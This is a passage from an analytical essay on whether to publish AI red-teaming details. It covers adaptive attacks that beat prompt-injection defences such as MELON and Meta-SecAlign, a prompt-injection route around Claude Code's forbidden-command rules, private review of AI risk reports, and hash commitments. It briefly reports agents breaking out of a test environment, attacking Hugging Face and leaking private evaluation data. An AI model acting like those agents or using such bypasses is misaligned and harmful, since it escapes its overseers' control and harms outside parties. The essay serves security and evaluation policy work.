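One study separates knowledge from effort, at least for one defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used automated search, a model trained by trial and error to write attacks, a method that works from a model's internal calculations, and human volunteers. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

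AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that use extra prompting to keep the model on the user's task. An adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a retrained model whose weights Chen and colleagues released, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attackers in these tests could use what they knew about each defence, but they also tried much harder than the original testers, so the increases reflect both knowledge and effort.

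The exception was MELON, which tries to catch injected instructions by running the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON attributes the call to something in the data. The method relies partly on attackers not knowing how the second run works. Without information about MELON, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time on an open Llama model. Its success rate rose to 95% when they gave it the MELON paper and code.

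Persistence alone was enough for 76% of attacks to succeed against MELON, and knowing about the defence raised that by 19 points to 95%. The share of attacks that MELON stopped therefore fell from 24% to 5%, so disclosure removed almost four-fifths of its protection. A buyer would probably regard either rate as a failure. The 19-point gap applies to one defence on one model, and I would expect a smaller gap for defences that don't depend on a secret.

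For each case, the trained attacker made 160 attempts, in 32 sessions of five, and learned from the results. If someone did this to a hosted assistant, its maker would have 160 chances to notice.

The automated search also saw each injection scanner's confidence score, which outsiders normally can't see, along with its decision to block or allow. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four scanners and 71% of the time against the fourth. One of the three was Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public, so keeping the design private didn't protect it from an attacker who could see its scores. There is no comparison in which the search saw no scores, so we can't tell how much they contributed. A vendor can easily hide them from customers.

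Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 challenges. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100%, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues stress that people succeeded even with limited information and feedback. However, participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a stranger emailing a law firm couldn't do. The result suggests that determined people don't need a description of the defence to beat it if they can see how the agent reacts.

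The team published its methods and several sample attacks, some of them truncated. It judged that keeping the results private would be more dangerous than publishing them, because companies would keep relying on defences that don't work.

### The Claude Code leak

The nearest thing to a natural experiment on disclosing an agent's configuration occurred on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that led to the original code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Within hours, people had copied it to several public sites. The code contained system prompts, about 40 tools and each tool's permission checks. The leak did not include the model's weights, customer data or login credentials.

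Within days, the security company Adversa AI reported a serious flaw in Claude Code, which lets users list commands it must never run. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), under certain conditions the permission system stopped applying those rules and asked for approval instead, without telling the user that the rules were off. An attacker could create those conditions through prompt injection and might then steal passwords or keys. In Adversa's tests, the model itself refused some obviously malicious commands, but Adversa warned that subtler ones might get through.

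The timing suggests that the leak helped. Adversa had also probably read the leaked source, because it quoted a programmer's comment from the code, and the compressed version that customers install normally omits such comments. But it may not have needed the source to find the flaw.

Skilled attackers could already extract the prompts from the installed program, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the program also contained the code in compressed form. Some 2025 versions had reportedly included the same kind of debugging file before Anthropic withdrew them. For skilled attackers *q* was high, although readable code with its original names and comments would still have saved them time.

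Publicity is another possible explanation. The post announcing the leak drew millions of views, which led many more people to look at Claude Code. Some of them might have found flaws in the old compressed code if it had received the same attention.

Simply comparing the number of infected users before and after the leak on 31 March would overstate the harm it caused, because an unrelated attack happened the same day. For about three hours, criminals distributed malware through axios, a software package that Claude Code depends on. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during that time may have received it.

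The leak could also help criminals who never attack the agent itself. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that criminals might use the code to build convincing copies of Claude Code that install malware. She was describing a risk rather than past cases. The uplift formula leaves out this harm because it counts only attacks on the real product.

Neither outlet reports that attackers used the flaw Adversa found, or says when it was fixed. The leak therefore shows that source code can help someone find a serious flaw quickly, though in this case a company found and reported it. To estimate the effect on attackers, researchers would need at least a count of flaws and attacks for several months before and after the leak. They would also have to account for new features, which bring new flaws, and for better tools for finding flaws.

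### What happened after software flaws became public

Researchers have counted attacks on ordinary software before and after disclosure, but such data have always been scarce. Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cited one main exception, earlier work that found that the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. If so, half of the first year's exploits come in the first three months.

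Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspicious. They recorded attacks during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the attacks to a random sample of 328 known flaws. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

They estimated the effect of publishing and patching in more than one way. The figures below are changes in attacks per computer per day.

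| Event | Comparing average changes | Regression that allows for differences between flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patching a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publishing and patching a secret flaw together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Publication is associated with more attacks under both methods, but one estimate is almost seven times the other. The methods also give opposite results on whether patching a public flaw reduces or increases attacks. When the team also allowed for the time since publication and patching, it found that patching reduced attacks on flaws that were already public. I trust the direction of the publication effect more than any estimate of its size.

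Patches themselves seem to have given attackers information. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch, and 40 days after when there was none.

The study counts attempted break-ins, not successful ones. It therefore measures how many people try, which the uplift formula leaves out. Honeypots also can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which may be the ones a law firm fears most.

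A later study is closer to the decision the security firm faces. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws whose details became fully public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the possible targets. It didn't change the total volume of attacks, but they came earlier in the life of the flaw.

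Full disclosure can increase the damage even though the total number of attacks didn't change, because earlier attacks are more likely to reach people who haven't yet installed a patch. The effect of full disclosure was also stronger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff.

The two studies are compatible because Arora and colleagues compared published flaws with secret ones, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of disclosing a flaw. If prompt injection behaved like those software flaws, posting the 12 emails instead of only reporting that they exist would mainly make attacks happen sooner. Prompt injection may behave differently, because blocking the 12 emails wouldn't stop new ones.

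Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software, which weakens part of Schneier's argument for full disclosure. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by some of the same researchers, which found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. Disclosure may speed up repairs without making future software more secure.

### AI shortens the time from detail to attack

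The delays in these studies are much longer than attackers need today. In 2002 and 2003, the first attack followed a published patch by about 16 days on average. The Decoder has since reported a case in which AI turned a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The two figures measure different things, since an attacker may wait weeks to use an exploit, but building one no longer takes long enough to give users much time to update.

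The Claude Code leak is another example of this speed. SecurityWeek quotes a report that two people with ten AI agents and a laptop took a few hours to recreate the product's source code from the leaked material and share it. In the MELON experiment, a language model quickly devised better attacks using the paper and code. Someone who couldn't have understood the paper might now get much of the benefit by giving it to a model.

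AI can both reduce and increase the uplift an attacker gets from publication. It makes system prompts easier to extract, which raises *q*, and helps attackers succeed without the published detail, which raises *s*₀. Both changes make publication matter less. But AI also helps more people use what testers publish, and use it sooner. Anyone could already copy the firm's 12 emails, but rewriting them to get past a scanner that blocks the exact wording took skill. A language model can now do some of that work. No study has measured the net effect for agents.

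The change in speed is easier to interpret, because it affects a vendor even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose the vendor needs ten days to repair the product. If an attacker needs two weeks to turn a published detail into an attack, users are never exposed, but if the attacker needs only an afternoon, they are exposed for almost all ten days.

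## Can private review replace publication?

If an attacker could use the 12 emails within an afternoon, the firm has a good reason to keep them private. But readers then can't check that all 12 worked. A common compromise is to publish a summary and let approved reviewers see the rest. This helps readers only if the reviewers can find mistakes and are free to report them.

### Forms of private review

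Some reviewers, such as government institutes, run their own tests. A few of these institutes also receive material from developers, such as the system prompts given to the EU's AI Office. A private test set, like the one MLCommons keeps for its AILuminate benchmark, gives an evaluator similar control over a test.

Other reviewers read the records of someone else's test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. For one report, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Maple and colleagues also suggest confidential appendices. For the email assistant, an appendix could hold the 100 emails and their transcripts, which a law firm's security consultant could read under a confidentiality agreement.

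Reading the records could show that the firm had counted a harmless message as a success, but not whether the same emails would work again. A reviewer who doubts the 12% itself therefore needs access to the assistant.

### What reviewers have corrected

Private review has corrected at least one published claim. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met its threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It disclosed that five had first answered otherwise, but said that follow-up conversations had resolved these cases.

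According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the same survey and stated that all five employees had changed their answers. METR learned otherwise only from later correspondence, and even then it saw just summaries of the follow-up conversations. If the company doesn't hand over the relevant record, a reviewer can miss an error just as the public can.

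The March review contains another correction. Anthropic had published results on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Anthropic also revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

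None of this overturned a main conclusion. METR considered the survey inadequate evidence, partly because the lowest risk an employee could choose was "<50% chance". It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use. Both reviews assessed broad arguments about risk, not attack success rates. Checking whether 12 emails worked should be easier than checking an argument about catastrophe, but these reviews don't show how often a private reviewer would catch a miscount.

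### Proving that a file hasn't changed

Cryptography can help readers who can't see a withheld file. A commitment lets someone fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who has a file can compute its hash, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to make two different files with the same hash.

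The assistant's maker could commit to its system prompt even though the firm's testers never saw it:

1. On the day of the test, the maker saves the exact 900-word prompt and generates a long random value.
2. It joins the two, computes the hash and sends only the hash to the firm.
3. The firm prints the hash in its dated report, while the maker keeps the prompt and the random value secret.
4. Later, the maker gives both to an approved reviewer, or to everyone once it has retired the prompt. The recipient computes the hash again and compares it with the printed one.

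If the two hashes match, the maker already had that exact text when the report came out. This could settle a dispute if, for example, the maker claimed a year later that its prompt had always warned the assistant about past correspondents. If the original prompt had no such warning, the maker couldn't produce a text that had one and still matched the hash.

The random value stops people from testing guesses about the file's contents against the hash. Without it, an attacker who had extracted a nearly perfect copy of the prompt could try small variations until one matched. Short secrets would be even easier to guess. If the maker committed to the model's dated release without a random value, an attacker could hash every plausible date in less than a second. With 128 random bits added, the attacker would have to guess those too.

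A matching hash doesn't prove that the assistant used that prompt during the test, since the maker could have committed to a tidier version. It also doesn't prove that the 12% is right. A firm that had miscounted its successes could commit to the faulty records and later prove only that it hadn't altered them.

Commitments are more useful when a reviewer chooses what to open. The firm could publish a separate hash for each of its 100 transcripts, and a reviewer could then ask for ten at random. If the firm had scored 20 of the 100 wrongly, the reviewer would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The firm couldn't swap in better transcripts after learning which ten the reviewer wanted, and the other 90 would stay private.

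### Recomputing results without seeing the experiment

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had a strong reason to withhold material from *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, because some of the software flaws they studied had no patch. They asked AI agents to exploit or repair flaws in five non-public software environments. The agents scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in the other three.

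The team released anonymised outcome tables, the scripts that analyse them and a list of hashes. It withheld the source code, exploit instructions, patches and full transcripts while vendors dealt with the flaws. It doesn't say which files the hashes cover, so it is unclear whether they commit the team to a fixed version of the withheld material.

An outsider can recompute the paper's numerical tables from the public files. In one environment, for example, the average score was 0.603 for attacks and 0.083 for repairs, a difference of −0.520. Averaging the differences for all five environments gives −0.164, matching the figure in the paper. Recomputing the tables would expose an arithmetic mistake or a conclusion that the recorded scores don't support.

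An outsider can't check whether each run deserved its score, because the detailed scoring rules and test inputs are private. This matters because tests can miss faults. When the team replayed 41 of the tests for one task, seven passed a broken version of the software, although a separate control caught the problem.

In another experiment, agents took turns defending and attacking the same software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Anyone can confirm that count from the tables, but a win could mean that the attacker got past the repair or that the repair had broken the software. The team reviewed the patches in detail in only five of these rounds, so even they can't say how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working repair.

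Heldt and colleagues invite other researchers to request controlled access and offer to help them reproduce the whole study. That would give those researchers most of what the public files leave out. But Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models they tested keep changing, an obstacle that access can't remove.

### Two institutes and one set of scenarios

A second team may be able to check a result without copying the first team's set-up. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tried this in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks in which an agent had to handle sensitive data with no attacker involved. In one, the agent had to send outside partners a meeting summary without revealing that its company was considering suing them.

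Each institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12 on the same three models, ten times per task. They used the same criteria and judge model, but built their test software separately. For example, Singapore's simulated user talked to the agent directly, while Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

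| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of tasks. A buyer who relied on this measure would have chosen Model B using either institute's results.

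The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the rates differ by 23 points. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in a single comparison about 1% of the time, and in at least one of six comparisons about 6% of the time. The difference came from task completion. Model B fully completed the task in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's, while it met every safety criterion in 100% and 98%.

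Similar overall rates can also come from different behaviour. On Korea's tasks, Model C's overall rates in Korea's and Singapore's software were less than one point apart. But 19% of the safety criteria didn't apply in Korea's software because the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. Singapore also left eight unfinished runs out of its figure. Each rate comes from only about 60 runs, so chance could easily have shifted any of them by several points.

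Baek and colleagues took the differences as a sign that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. That conclusion is fair for exact rates, though the rankings held up well. If a second firm tested the email assistant from a good description, it could probably tell whether the 12% was far off, but not whether the true figure was 12% or 20%. The comparison might be less reliable with an attacker involved, because the second firm would also have to match the first firm's skill at writing attacks. Both institutes also used the same judge and criteria, so agreement between their results couldn't reveal a mistake in the judge or the criteria.

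The public can't repeat the exercise because the paper doesn't name the three models. Readers know that two institutes got similar results for "Model B", but they don't know which model that is, so they can't choose or avoid it.

### Who controls the reviewer

The company under review often decides who reviews it and what they may publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked both reviews before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, though METR could disclose that it had. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It used neither power on the survey review. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

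A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. If the company does use it, the public may never see the harshest reviews. Anthropic reduced this second problem by letting METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

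OpenAI gave outsiders a different kind of access after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn whether the missing material matters without seeing it, but it can't cover records the investigators never saw. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

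Researchers without an invitation have fewer options. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and decides which of them to use. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that such programmes favour people with connections to the leading companies. Other researchers worry about losing their accounts or job prospects. If the email assistant's maker approved every reviewer, it could pass over the people most likely to find fault.

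### Legal risk for independent researchers

A researcher who doubts the firm's 12% could subscribe to the assistant and send test emails to their own account, but the product's terms might forbid it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says that leading AI companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or lawsuits. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for legal protection. Cohen and Sherrets add in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws.

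In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. Cohen told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A test for prompt injection looks a lot like ordinary security research, so the policy may be more likely to cover it than to cover a test of whether a chatbot gives harmful advice. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

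HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, introduced a "safe harbor" for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, so it doesn't help researchers who test the systems of a company that hasn't adopted it. HackerOne benefits commercially when companies invite more testing, but that doesn't make the protection less useful.

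Researchers who are allowed to test a system aren't always free to publish at once. In its policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, but supports their right to publish eventually and asks only to coordinate the timing. These terms are reasonable for the text of an attack, but less so for a corrected success rate.

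### Cost and leaks

Private review takes skilled people's time, and they have to repeat it for the next version. METR began reviewing the survey on 6 March 2026 and published its review on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover. The two institutes' comparison took 720 runs and required building everything twice. A small company could afford to have someone read ten transcripts, but probably not a second full evaluation of every release.

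Each reviewer is also another place secrets can leak from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, an attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice, partly because the models' developer had given it the credits for free. The free credits also suggest how much a reviewer can depend on the companies it reviews.

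In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to the most advanced AI models probed METR's public systems. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in the database by mistake. An outside researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it.

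Companies can also lose control of private tests. Heldt and colleagues note that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If the firm's emails leaked the same way, attackers would have them before the assistant's maker knew it needed to hurry.

The firm could lower the risk by having reviewers read the emails at its office instead of sending out copies. But the firm would then control how much time they had and which files they could open, as OpenAI did with its investigators.
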